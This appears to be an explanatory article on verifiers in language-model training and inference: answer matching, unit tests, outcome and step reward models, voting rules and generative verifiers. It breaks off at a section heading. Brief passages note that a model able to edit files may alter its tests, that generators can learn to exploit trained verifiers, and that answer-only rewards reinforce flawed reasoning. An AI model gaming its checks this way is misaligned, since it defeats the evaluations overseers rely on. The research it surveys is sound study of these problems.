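# Verifier-guided search and checking in language model training and inference

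## What is a verifier, and what does it add to a generator?

A verifier judges a proposed answer to a problem by scoring, accepting, or rejecting it. In work on language models, the answers come from a model called the generator. The verifier may be a person, another language model, or a short program that compares a number with an answer key. Together the two can solve more problems than the generator alone, because a model that fails on its first attempt often succeeds on a later one, and the verifier can pick out the successful attempt.

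In an early and influential version of this arrangement, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, 2021) trained one model to write solutions to grade-school word problems and a second to estimate the probability that a solution is correct. They used GSM8K, a set of 8,500 problems they had collected. For each test problem, the generator wrote 100 solutions and the system returned the one with the highest score. With models of 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), this did slightly better than a single answer from a 175-billion-parameter model, which is about 30 times larger. Those problems are now too easy for current models, but systems still use separate models to write and check solutions.

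### How a generator writes a solution

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, describes a loop in which the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects one, appends it to the text and starts again. The selection is usually a random draw, known as sampling. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is, with lower temperatures favouring the most probable tokens and higher ones spreading the chances more evenly.

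Two runs on the same question can therefore differ in the first line, and everything after that line depends on it. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the output should be identical every time. In practice, commercial services still return varying text, and Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* examines why. Variety is useful for verification. Cobbe and colleagues used temperature zero when they wanted a single answer and 0.7 when they wanted a hundred different ones.

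Variety matters partly because long solutions are unreliable. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) sets out and rejects one argument for that unreliability, which assumes that a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the others, and never repairs a mistake. Under those assumptions, the model completes t steps without error with probability p^t, which is only 37% for a hundred steps at p = 0.99. According to the paper, errors instead concentrate in a few key tokens, grammar and context nearly determine the rest, and models routinely correct themselves midway.

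The experimental evidence is more mixed. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) gave models a dictionary that paired words with integers and asked them to keep a running sum, a task that needs neither planning nor outside knowledge. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time, but even the best of them in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, accuracy on later turns dropped further, so the error rate per step grew as mistakes accumulated. Models that write out long reasoning before they answer did not show this effect, and the strongest one tested, GPT-5, carried out more than 2,100 steps in one go.

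An early mistake that goes unnoticed in a language model's solution makes the final answer wrong, even if every later line of arithmetic is sound. A fresh sample may not contain that mistake. Cobbe and colleagues made a stronger claim in 2021, that these models have no mechanism for correcting their own errors, but that is now out of date.

### Kinds of verifier, from most to least reliable

A verifier estimates the probability that a solution y to a problem x is correct, which *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* (2026) writes as V(y | x) ≈ Pr(c = 1 | x, y), with c = 1 meaning "correct". This requires a definition of "correct", which is usually that the final answer is right, whatever the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues labelled their training data this way and accepted that some solutions would reach the right number through flawed reasoning.

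Proof checkers are at the top of the scale. Lean is a language for writing theorems and proofs that a computer can check, and its kernel, a small trusted program, accepts a proof only if every step follows the rules. The remaining risk is in the theorem's statement, because the kernel will accept a correct proof of the wrong statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems and reported 4,833 findings. Automatic checks certified 398 of them, including false statements with counterexamples and vacuous theorems.

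In answer matching, a program extracts the final answer from a solution and compares it with a reference. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) tested three common matchers on mathematics problems. More than 99% of the answers each matcher accepted were correct, but on average the matchers also rejected 14% of correct answers. A matcher may reject "180 minutes" because the key has "3 hours". *TinyV* (2025) lists rejections over smaller differences, such as an interval written (3, ∞) where the key has (3, +∞). Matching also needs a reference answer, so it is mostly limited to training and benchmarks, where the answers are already known.

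Unit tests do not need a model solution. They run a candidate program on chosen inputs and compare the outputs with the expected ones. They err in both directions:

- **Too lenient.** Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, report what happened when researchers expanded the tests for HumanEval, a set of programming exercises, 80-fold. Measured success fell by as much as 28.9%, so the original tests had let many faulty programs through.
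- **Too strict.** Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took 122 contest problems and ran the solutions listed as correct against the problems' own tests. For 35 of the problems, some of those solutions failed.

Some verifiers are themselves language models. A trained scorer is a model adapted to output a number, and a prompted judge is a general-purpose model instructed to grade. Their great advantage is that they don't need a reference answer to run, but they make more mistakes than tests. Gupta and Joshi cite a language-model verifier that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers on a set of 500 competition problems and rejected 16.2% of right ones. AceMath-7B-RM, a trained scorer, accepted only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Some judges have approved a response consisting of a single colon.

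The generator is the least reliable verifier of its own output, since whatever led it into a mistake may also keep it from noticing the mistake on review. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2022) found that the probabilities Google's PaLM-540B assigned to its own solutions were so close together that they barely separated right from wrong.

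This order is rough because reliability involves two numbers, the rate of wrong acceptances and the rate of wrong rejections. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the balance between them depends more on what a verifier checks and who built it than on its family. A mechanical check can also give a wrong verdict. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) labels compilers and tests "deterministic" and model judges "probabilistic", but determinism only means that the same program gets the same verdict each time. Some tests are not even deterministic. Brown and colleagues found that 11.3% of the problems in SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs, had tests whose results changed between runs on the same code. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (2026) adds that a model that can edit files may alter the tests themselves.

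### Choosing among candidates

Given N candidates, there are three common ways to settle on one answer.

Best-of-N submits the candidate with the highest verifier score. Majority vote ignores scores and submits the most common final answer. Wang and colleagues introduced it for language models under the name self-consistency. With 40 samples per question, it raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on GSM8K from 56.5% to 74.4%. They attributed this to different correct lines of reasoning tending to reach the same answer, while wrong ones tend to reach different answers. Voting can therefore work even when most samples are wrong. If 30% are correct, the correct answer wins as long as no single wrong answer reaches 30%. Voting fails when a wrong answer is the most common, and in its plain form it does not apply to essays or programs, because two good answers rarely match word for word.

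A weighted vote combines the two ideas by adding up the verifier's scores for each distinct answer and submitting the answer with the largest total. That total equals the number of candidates with the answer times their average score, so a common answer with mediocre scores can beat a rare one with high scores. *Best-of-Majority* (2025) proves that on some problems weighted voting falls short by a fixed amount however many samples one draws, even when the scores are exact. As a compromise, Cobbe and colleagues let only the highest-scoring candidates vote. With 100 samples, letting the top three to five vote worked best.

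A problem from GSM8K shows how the rules can pick different answers. A kennel keeps 3 German Shepherds and 2 Bulldogs. Each Shepherd eats 5 kg of food a day and each Bulldog eats 3 kg. How much food do the dogs need in a week? The right answer is 147 kg. Models in the 2021 experiments gave the wrong answers 56 and 49 used below, but the pool of five and the scores are invented for illustration.

| Candidate | Working | Answer | Sharp verifier | Blunt verifier | Poor verifier |
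|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 × 7 = 35; 3 × 7 = 21; 35 + 21 | 56 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 5 + 3 = 8 a day; 8 × 7 | 56 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 3 × 5 = 15; 2 × 3 = 6; 21 a day; 21 × 7 | 147 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 5 × 7 = 35; 2 × 7 = 14; 35 + 14 | 49 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | One dog of each breed eats 8 a day; 7 × 8 | 56 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

Majority vote submits 56, because three candidates leave out the number of dogs. With the sharp verifier, best-of-5 selects candidate 3, and so does the weighted vote, by 0.90 to 0.30. The blunt verifier also ranks candidate 3 first, so best-of-5 still selects it, but the weighted vote submits 56 because its three copies now total 0.90 against 0.60. With the poor verifier, both rules submit 56. The arithmetic in every row is correct, so a verifier that only checked sums could not tell the candidates apart. It would have to detect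 that candidates 1, 2 and 5 calculate food for only one dog of each breed.

### Success is coverage times selection

In the kennel example, the generator had produced a correct candidate. Coverage, also written pass@N, is the probability that at least one of N candidates is correct. If each sample on a given problem is independently correct with probability q, coverage on that problem is 1 − (1 − q)^N.

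Whatever rule makes the choice, it can only submit something from the pool. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, write the consequence as an identity:

P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(a correct one is selected, given that one exists)

Splitting success into coverage and selection is elementary accounting, but it helps show whether a failure lies in generating a correct answer or in selecting one. With a perfect verifier, the selection factor is 1 and success equals coverage. With any other verifier, more samples can raise coverage while the selection factor falls. Brown and colleagues measured this on competition mathematics with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. Between 100 and 10,000 samples, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, but success with voting or a trained scorer rose at most from 40.50% to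 41.41%. The selection factor, which is success divided by coverage, therefore fell from about 49% to 42%. The additional correct answers were rare, and voting selects the most common answer.

Yang and colleagues isolated the second factor by keeping the candidates fixed and changing only the selection rule. Five models had each written three programs for each of 100 programming tasks. When each model read its own three programs and chose one, 376 of the 500 submissions were correct. When the program that passed the most public examples was chosen instead, 453 were correct. Much of the difference arose because the judging stage often returned no usable choice. Keeping the first available program in those cases recovered 61 submissions and reduced the gap to 16. On mathematics, where there were no examples to run, a model judge with the same fallback got 186 of 292 problems right and voting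 got 182.

The first factor also has limits. If q is zero for some problem, neither more samples nor a verifier will help, a case that *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) calls a blind spot. Averages hide such cases. For a model that is right 10% of the time overall, 20 samples give 88% coverage if q is 0.1 on every problem. If q is instead 0.2 on half the problems and zero on the other half, 20 samples give 49% coverage, and more samples can never raise it above 50%.

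Training a generator for its best single answer can also reduce its coverage. As Cobbe and colleagues trained theirs for longer, its single answers kept improving, but the chance that at least one of 100 samples was correct peaked within the first few passes over the data and then fell. The model had become overconfident, and its samples were too similar. They stopped training after two passes and relied on the verifier to compensate for the weaker single answers.

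*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) compares selectors by how much of the gap between majority-vote accuracy and coverage each one closes. If majority vote gets 60%, coverage is 80% and a verifier gets 70%, the verifier closes half the gap.

### Where a verifier can act

So far, the verifier has scored only finished solutions. It can also score partial solutions during generation, so that the system drops weak beginnings and uses more computation on promising ones. *Trust but Verify! A Survey on Verification Design for Test-time Scaling* (Venktesh, Rathee and Anand, 2025) groups both uses under test-time scaling, which means using extra computation to answer a question while the model stays fixed. Judging a partial solution requires a score for each step. *Verifier-Guided Self-Consistency* treats that score as the probability that a step is correct given that the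 earlier ones were, and multiplies the scores to rate the whole solution.

The third place is training, where the verdicts change the generator itself. There are two main routes:

- **Fine-tuning** continues the training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. It adjusts the parameters so that the model gives those examples a higher probability. A verifier can do the choosing, by keeping only the solutions that pass.
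- **Reinforcement learning** has the model produce its own attempts, gives each one a reward, and adjusts the parameters so that well-rewarded attempts become more likely. When the reward comes from an automatic check of each answer, researchers call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. In a common version the model writes a group of solutions to the same problem, and the update favours those that score above the group's average.

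When a verifier only checks answers after generation, a wrong verdict affects one answer, but in training, the update makes the model more likely to produce whatever the verifier accepted, including mistakes.

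## How is a verifier trained, and should it score steps or whole solutions?

Researchers train verifiers on labeled solutions. The easiest label to get is whether the final answer matches the answer key. Training on these labels produces an outcome verifier, usually called an outcome reward model (ORM), which assigns one score to a complete solution. A step verifier, or process reward model (PRM), scores each step, so training one requires a label for each step. Those labels are harder to get, and researchers disagree about what they should mean.

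### Training on final answers

Cobbe and colleagues trained their outcome verifier in three stages:

1. They fine-tuned the generator for two passes over GSM8K's 7,500 training problems and their human-written solutions.
2. The generator wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and a program labelled each one correct or incorrect by its final answer.
3. They trained a second model for one pass over these solutions, up to 750,000 in all, to predict the label.

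The verifier was a language model that started from the generator's parameters, which worked slightly better than starting from the original pretrained model. The researchers reserved one token in the vocabulary and used the model's output for that token, adjusted by two learned numbers, as the score. The other tokens kept their normal role, so the verifier could keep learning to predict the text of solutions while it learned to judge them. Adding this language-modelling objective improved the verifier. The researchers reasoned that learning how solutions usually read helps a model tell good ones from bad ones.

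They also had the verifier give a score after every token, not only at the end. The target at every token was 1 if the full solution reached the right answer and 0 if it did not, so a score partway through estimates the chance that the solution will reach the right answer. These token-level verifiers learned more slowly than verifiers that scored only the finished solution, but they ended up better because the solution-level verifiers soon began to overfit, fitting the training examples at the expense of new ones. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, brought the solution-level verifiers up to a similar level. Much of the benefit of token-level scores may therefore have been protection against overfitting.

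Overfitting is a particular danger in this setup. All the correct solutions to a training problem share one final answer, so a verifier can do well in training by memorising that answer and ignoring the reasoning. Cobbe and colleagues thought this was probably why verification did not help when the training set was small. The 175-billion-parameter verifiers needed fewer training problems to become useful than the 6-billion-parameter ones did. With the full training set, verification produced a gain that the team likened to that from making the model 30 times larger.

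A large generator with a small verifier did much better than a small generator with a large verifier, which suggested to the researchers that verifiers often relied on coarse cues. With the 6-billion-parameter verifier, accuracy rose until there were about 400 candidates per problem, and then fell. The researchers thought this was because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

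### Right answers from wrong reasoning

More fundamentally, labels based on final answers cannot distinguish a sound solution from a lucky one. In the kennel problem, the dogs eat 21 kg a day, or 147 kg a week. Suppose a solution multiplies 3 dogs by 7 days to get 21, then multiplies by 7 days again. It also reaches 147, so the program labels it correct, and the verifier learns to reward the faulty reasoning.

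Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) measured how often this happens in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*. They tested a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and measured two error rates separately. Final-answer error is the share of problems with a wrong answer. Trace error is the share of correctly answered problems where human annotators found at least one wrong step in the reasoning. In one example, a solution reaches the correct answer of 12 face masks through the statement that a man "goes out 6 face masks every day".

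The team also trained a step verifier. Annotators read model-written solutions and marked the first major mistake in each, which could be a false statement or a step that had to be undone before the solution could succeed. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and the mistake and all later steps counted as incorrect. After cleaning, the dataset had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions. The table compares the two verifiers, each used in a weighted vote over 96 candidates.

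| How the generator was trained | How the answer was chosen | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| To imitate human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| To imitate human solutions | Outcome verifier | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| To imitate human solutions | Step verifier | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| On its own solutions that reached the right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| On its own solutions that reached the right answer | Outcome verifier | 16.6% | 12.4% |

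Training the generator on final answers alone barely changed how often it was right, but it made flawed reasoning much more common. The choice of verifier mattered much less. The gap in trace error between the outcome verifier and the step verifier is too small to interpret, because each rate was measured on only 200 problems and the annotators often disagreed. The outcome verifier's trace error is 0.6% if a step counts as wrong only when both annotators objected, and 8.3% if one objection is enough. The two verifiers were also not independent, since the step verifier was initialized with the outcome verifier's parameters.

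Surprisingly, the outcome verifier reduced flawed reasoning even though its training labels depended only on the final answer. Uesato and colleagues found that its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels it was trained on only 77% of the time. The result was similar when they compared only the last step, so the gap isn't explained just by the verifier being unable to foresee later mistakes. They attribute it to the model finding it easier to recognise sound steps than to work out the answer itself. They warned that this may not hold in other domains, where bad reasoning is more likely to lead to a well-rated result.

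### Human labels at scale

On this evidence, paying people to label steps helped very little. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with far more labels and harder problems. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 as the base model and ran their experiments on MATH, a set of 12,500 competition problems.

Annotators gave each step one of three labels. A positive step was correct and made progress, a neutral step was correct and reasonable but made no progress, and a negative step was wrong or unreasonable. Annotators saw the final answer but no reference solution, to avoid biasing them towards one approach. For most of the project they stopped at the first negative step, which reduced the labelling work and made the comparison with outcome labels fairer. Step labels then give the same information as outcome labels for a correct solution,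 and add only the location of the first mistake for an incorrect one. The dataset, PRM800K, contains about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions.

The researchers scored many solutions with their current step verifier and sent annotators the highest-scoring ones with wrong final answers, because a verifier learns little from obvious mistakes. The verifier had to be wrong about at least one step in each of these solutions, unless the answer check had erred. The researchers retrained the verifier on the new labels and repeated the process over ten rounds. Machine-learning researchers call this kind of selection active learning.

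In the main test, the generator produced 1,860 solutions to each of 500 held-out problems. Choosing the solution with the highest step verifier score solved 78.2% of the problems, compared with 72.4% for an outcome verifier and 69.6% for majority vote. The step verifier's lead grew with the number of candidates. On 234 questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 candidates each, the step verifier scored 72.9%, the outcome verifier 63.8% and majority vote 61.3%. The outcome verifier did worse than majority vote on all three Advanced Placement exams (calculus, chemistry and physics) and better only on the mathematics competitions.

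This comparison has a weakness that Lightman and colleagues pointed out themselves. The two verifiers had learned from different solutions, and the outcome verifier's training set was about ten times larger. To isolate the effect of the labels, they ran a second experiment with much smaller models, in which the large step verifier stood in for the human annotators. They took one set of solutions and labelled it in three ways:

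- **Step labels:** the large verifier judged each step, up to the first mistake.
- **Whole-solution labels from the large verifier:** a solution counted as correct only if every step passed.
- **Final-answer labels:** a program checked the answer.

Verifiers trained on step labels did best at every training set size, followed by those trained on whole-solution labels and then final-answer labels. Final-answer labels did worst because they also reward solutions that reach the right answer through faulty reasoning. The researchers think step labels did better than whole-solution labels because they show where a mistake is. Most attempts at a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so marking a whole solution "incorrect" gives the verifier little information, and it has to infer which step was wrong. In the same simulated setting, active learning achieved the same result with about 2.6 times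 fewer labels. An attempt to retrain, along the way, the model that selected solutions for labeling was unstable and brought no gain.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the controlled experiment, a few step labels did about as well as many outcome labels, and Uesato and colleagues had made roughly that comparison. GSM8K solutions are also short, so there are fewer steps where a mistake could go unnoticed. OpenAI's step verifier still made errors, especially in counting. For example, it accepted a claim that a sequence repeats every 12 terms when it repeats every 10.

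Lightman and colleagues also preferred step labels for safety reasons. They argued that rewarding steps people endorse should produce reasoning people can follow, while rewarding outcomes can reinforce any method that scores well. But they did not train a generator against their verifier, so the study does not test this argument.

### Step labels without annotators

Few groups can afford 800,000 human judgements. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Math-Shepherd*, replaced them with sampling. (This is a different team from the Wang and colleagues who introduced self-consistency.) To label a step, they cut the solution off just after it and had a model, the "completer", finish the solution several times from there. If the continuations reach the known right answer, the prefix is probably sound. They turned the results into labels in two ways. A hard label is 1 if any continuation succeeds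 and 0 otherwise. A soft label is the share that succeed. The verifier then learns to output a score r for each step that minimises the cross-entropy against the label y, summed over the steps:

−Σ [ y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r) ]

With soft labels, the score that minimises this loss is the completer's average success rate from that point. With hard labels, it is the chance that at least one of N continuations succeeds, a standard that becomes more lenient as N grows. If a step is wrong but each continuation still has a 10% chance of succeeding, the chance that the step is labelled 1 is 34% with 4 continuations, 57% with 8 and 81% with 16.

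The team saw this effect when they compared hard and soft labels with their own hand labels for 160 GSM8K steps. Hard labels were 86% accurate with 4 continuations. With more continuations, hard labels became less accurate, while soft labels kept moving closer to the human ones. Verifiers trained on either kind performed about equally well, so the team used hard labels because they were simpler to train on.

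When a 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model generated 256 candidates per problem, best-of-N with *Math-Shepherd* solved 44.5% of the same 500 MATH problems, compared with 40.4% for an outcome verifier and 39.4% for majority vote. On GSM8K, it beat the outcome verifier by only 1.4 points. The automatic labels also gave better results than PRM800K on MATH, though not necessarily because they were more accurate. There were about four times as many, and the labeled solutions came from models similar to those being tested, whereas the PRM800K solutions came from GPT-4.

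The match between verifier and generator also mattered. When Wang and colleagues used a small verifier on a large generator's solutions, it did worse than majority vote. This is compatible with the 2021 finding in favour of large generators with small verifiers, which was about how to divide parameters between the two, not whether the verifier beat a vote. A verifier could also do worse than majority vote after reinforcement learning. Once the team had trained a 7-billion-parameter generator against a verifier, best-of-N with that verifier solved 41.1% of the MATH problems, while majority vote solved 42.3%.

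Labelling every step by sampling takes a lot of computation. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision*, reduced it with OmegaPRM, a method that finds the first mistake by repeated halving. It cuts a solution with a wrong answer in the middle and samples continuations from there. If any reach the correct answer, it treats the first half as sound and searches the second half; otherwise it searches the first. For a solution of 16 steps with 8 continuations per check, this takes about 4 checks and 32 continuations, whereas checking every step takes 128. OmegaPRM also stores the continuations in a tree and reuses them. Like the annotators at OpenAI, it prioritizes instructive failures, here wrong solutions that branch off from a prefix with a high success rate. With the same computation, it produced 75 times as many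 labels as the step-by-step method, and the team trained on 1.5 million of them.

Halving relies on the strong assumption that no continuation succeeds after a mistake. If the completer recovers from an error in the first half, the search moves to the second half and marks the wrong step as the mistake. The researchers acknowledged this noise but did not measure its effect.

In their headline result, Gemini Pro's accuracy on the 500 MATH problems rose from 51% to 69.4% with OmegaPRM and a weighted vote over 64 candidates. But a plain majority vote over the same number reached 67.2%, so the verifier contributed 2.2 of the 18.4 points. The weighted vote reached 67.6% with a verifier trained on PRM800K and 67.2% with one trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data.

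### Three meanings of a step score

Human annotators and sampling measure different things. Suppose 6 of 8 sampled continuations reach the right answer from just before a step, but only 2 of 8 do from just after it. The label for that step could target at least three different quantities.

| Target | Label in this case | Where the label comes from |
|---|---|---|
| The step is correct | The counts do not settle it | Someone or something has to read the step |
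| The prefix can still succeed | 1 as a hard label, 0.25 as a soft one | Continuations from after the step |
| The step raises the chance of success | 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.50 | Continuations from before and after |

The step may contain an error that the completer corrects a quarter of the time, or it may be a valid move, such as an awkward substitution, that leads to algebra the completer usually gets wrong. The counts are the same in both cases. They are also rough, because with 8 samples, each rate has a standard error of about 0.15, and the difference between the rates has a standard error of about 0.22.

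Under strict assumptions, the first two targets coincide. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) defines step correctness by two axioms: if every step is correct, the answer is correct, and if any step is incorrect, the answer is incorrect. It follows that a step is correct exactly when at least one correct solution contains it. The second axiom fails when errors cancel out, as in the kennel solution that multiplied by 7 twice, or when a model notices its mistake and goes back, as models that reason at length routinely do.

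Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Rewarding Progress*, argue for the third target. If the aim is to reach right answers, they say, it is a mistake to insist that every step be correct, since a model may need trivial, repetitive or even wrong steps on the way to a solution. Scoring the prefix has a different drawback, which is that a poor step taken from a promising position can still score higher than a good step from a difficult one. They therefore score the change in the chance of success, which reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage:

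A(step) = Q(after the step) − Q(before the step)

Here Q is the probability of eventually reaching the right answer, which depends on which model finishes the solution. The team proposes using a separate model, called the prover, instead of the one being improved. In reinforcement learning, measuring progress with the generator itself gives the same update as rewarding final answers alone. The prover should be neither very weak nor very strong, because it would then fail or succeed regardless of the step it starts from, and its results wouldn't distinguish good steps from bad ones.

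One family of provers is the generator given K attempts instead of one. Such a prover's success rate is the generator's coverage, 1 − (1 − Q)^K, where Q is the chance that a single attempt succeeds. In the case above, the generator's success rate is 0.75 before the step and 0.25 after it. With K = 4 these rates become 0.996 and 0.684, so the drop shrinks from 0.50 to 0.31. With K = 32 both are practically 1 and the drop disappears. On a hard problem, extra attempts enlarge the change instead. If a good step raises the generator's chance from 0.02 to 0.10, a prover with four attempts goes from 0.08 to 0.34, which is much easier to detect.

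The experiments, on Google's Gemma models with 2, 9 and 27 billion parameters, fit this account. In search, a prover with four attempts worked better than one with two or 32. For the 27-billion-parameter generator, the 9-billion-parameter model was a better prover than the generator itself. Search guided by progress scores was over 8% more accurate than best-of-N with an outcome verifier. Some of that gain came from the search itself, because the gain was about 4% when the same scores only ranked finished solutions from the 9-billion-parameter model. Setlur and colleagues also reported that using progress scores as training rewards gave a gain of over 6% compared with outcome rewards, while earlier automatic step verifiers had added only 1–2%.

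Which of these targets is better depends on the verifier's purpose. A tutor who wants to show a student valid reasoning needs to know whether each step is correct, and progress scores can't establish that. If the goal is to find an answer that a program will check anyway, it matters less whether every step is correct.

### The case against sampled labels

Many builders of step verifiers wanted to label whether each step was correct, and used sampling as a cheaper substitute. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen team, criticises this practice because sampled labels depend heavily on the model that writes the continuations. When that model reaches the right answer through wrong steps, the labels can miss an error or place it at the wrong step. In the team's tests, verifiers trained on sampled labels were worse at judging steps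 than those trained on human labels or on labels from a language model instructed to find the mistake.

The team's remedy was to keep a solution only if sampling and the judge model placed the error at the same step, which left about 40% of the original 860,000 labelled samples. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first error in a solution, a verifier trained on this smaller set did significantly better than one trained on all the sampled labels.

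The verifier trained on just the samples where the two sources agreed did only about as well as one trained on the judge's labels for the full set. Filtering by agreement made the training set smaller, but it did not save labelling work, because both methods had to label every sample before their labels could be compared. When the three verifiers chose among complete solutions, they differed only marginally. A verifier can thus become better at locating errors without becoming noticeably better at picking right answers, so a best-of-N score is weak evidence that a step verifier can judge individual steps.

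Step labels can also come from formal tools. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes FOVER, which takes them from Z3, an automatic logic solver, and Isabelle, a proof assistant. *LeanPRM* (2026) does the same with Lean and uses the labels to train a verifier that reads ordinary mathematical prose. Both methods avoid the cost of experts and the guesswork of sampling. The survey also describes ActPRM, a hybrid that consults human annotators only where the automatic signals are uncertain.

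Better labels do not fix every problem with step verifiers. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that any trained step verifier is still a model making predictions, so a generator can learn to exploit it and its reasons are hard to inspect. The paper favors programmed checks on each step where the task allows them. Outside mathematics, it may also be unclear what counts as a correct step. *PRO-Step* (2026) covers systems that look up documents as they reason. In these systems, a step can be logically valid but unsupported by the retrieved passages, so the verifier has to judge both logic and support.

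### Turning step scores into one score

To choose between complete solutions, a system has to reduce each solution's step scores to one number. The usual options are to multiply the scores, take the lowest or take the last. With the invented scores below, each rule picks a different solution.

| Solution | Step scores | Product | Minimum | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.90 | 0.59 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
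| B | 0.99, 0.70, 0.97 | **0.67** | 0.70 | 0.97 |
| C | 0.98, 0.50, 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.50 | **0.99** |

If the scores are conditional probabilities of the kind described earlier, their product is the probability that every step is correct. The product penalises length, since ten steps at 0.95 give 0.60 and twenty give 0.36, even if the longer solution only includes more of the working. The minimum scores a solution by its weakest step. It is less biased against length, but it doesn't distinguish one doubtful step from five.

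The last score is the natural choice when each score estimates the chance that the whole solution will succeed, because the final estimate already reflects the earlier steps. Lightman and colleagues use their outcome verifier's score at the final token for this reason. The last score is a poor choice when the verifier scores the correctness of each step. In the table, it selects solution C, which has an earlier step that is as likely to be wrong as right.

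Problems arise when the rule for combining step scores doesn't match the verifier's training target. Luo and colleagues trained their verifier on soft labels, which estimate the chance of success from each prefix, and then multiplied the scores. If one bad step lowers that chance to 0.25 and it stays there for three more steps, the product counts the same mistake four times. Wang and colleagues used the minimum score, which suits hard labels better because, in principle, a prefix that can no longer succeed stays that way, so the lowest and last scores should agree. With soft labels, the minimum would penalise a correct solution whose estimated chance of success dipped partway through.

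Each progress score is the difference between two successive values of Q, so the scores for a solution sum to the final Q minus the starting Q. Since every candidate on a problem has the same starting Q, the sum of exact scores ranks finished solutions in the same order as the final Q. Setlur and colleagues used progress to guide the search and chose among the finished candidates by predicted final correctness.

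Lightman and colleagues found little difference between taking the product of the step scores and taking the minimum. They tried each method with neutral steps counted as good and as bad, and the four combinations solved between 77.4% and 78.2% of the problems, with 1,860 candidates per problem. They did not include the last step's score in the comparison.

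## Do verifiers judge better when they write out their reasoning?

A scorer like the one Cobbe and colleagues trained reads a solution and outputs a number. It cannot redo the arithmetic or return to the question first. A generative verifier writes an analysis of the solution before giving its verdict.

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from GSM8K in which a verifier that writes out its reasoning catches an error that a conventional scorer misses. Tim replaces a $60 cable package with Netflix, at $10 a month, and a bundle of Hulu and Disney Plus, which normally cost $10 each but are 20% cheaper together. The solution being checked puts the bundle at $8 and his savings at $42. The bundle should cost $16, so he saves $34. The conventional scorer gave the solution 0.999. The generative verifier worked out the price of the bundle, marked that step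 as wrong and gave the solution 0.0015.

### Reading a score from the word "yes"

To rank candidates, a system still needs a number. Zhang and colleagues end each analysis with the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?" and take the probability that the model assigns to the token "Yes":

score(x, y) = p("Yes" | x, y, analysis)

Two analyses of the same solution can disagree, because the model samples them like any other text. The team therefore samples K analyses, usually 32, and averages:

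score(x, y) = (1/K) × Σ p("Yes" | x, y, analysis k)

If nine analyses each independently reached the right verdict 70% of the time, their majority verdict would be right 90% of the time. Averaging would not correct a mistake that all the analyses share.

The benefit comes from writing out the reasoning and hardly at all from the yes/no format. The same kind of model, trained to answer "Yes" or "No" immediately, did only as well as a scorer or slightly better.

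The researchers trained the verifier on example analyses written by Google's Gemini 1.0 Pro. They kept an analysis only if its verdict was right, but this is a weak filter because a guess is right half the time. They got better analyses by also giving Gemini a reference solution that reached the correct answer. The verifier did not receive these reference solutions.

The resulting verifier, a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters, raised Gemini 1.0 Pro's accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 93.4%. It also did better than Gemini 1.0 Pro prompted to act as a judge, although Gemini is the more capable model. The table shows accuracy on harder questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, with verifiers trained only on grade-school problems.

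| MMLU subject | Single answer | Chosen by scorer | Chosen by generative verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary mathematics | 80.1% | 90.6% | 91.1% |
| High-school mathematics | 52.2% | 74.8% | 76.1% |
| College mathematics | 47.6% | 53.0% | 56.1% |
| Abstract algebra | 37.9% | 50.0% | 53.5% |

Most of the improvement over a single answer comes from using any trained verifier. Having the verifier write out its analysis adds another 0.5 to 3.5 points, with larger gains on harder subjects. On the MATH competition problems, the generative verifier matched the scorer's best-of-32 result with 6.4 times fewer solutions.

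### Judging each step, with and without code

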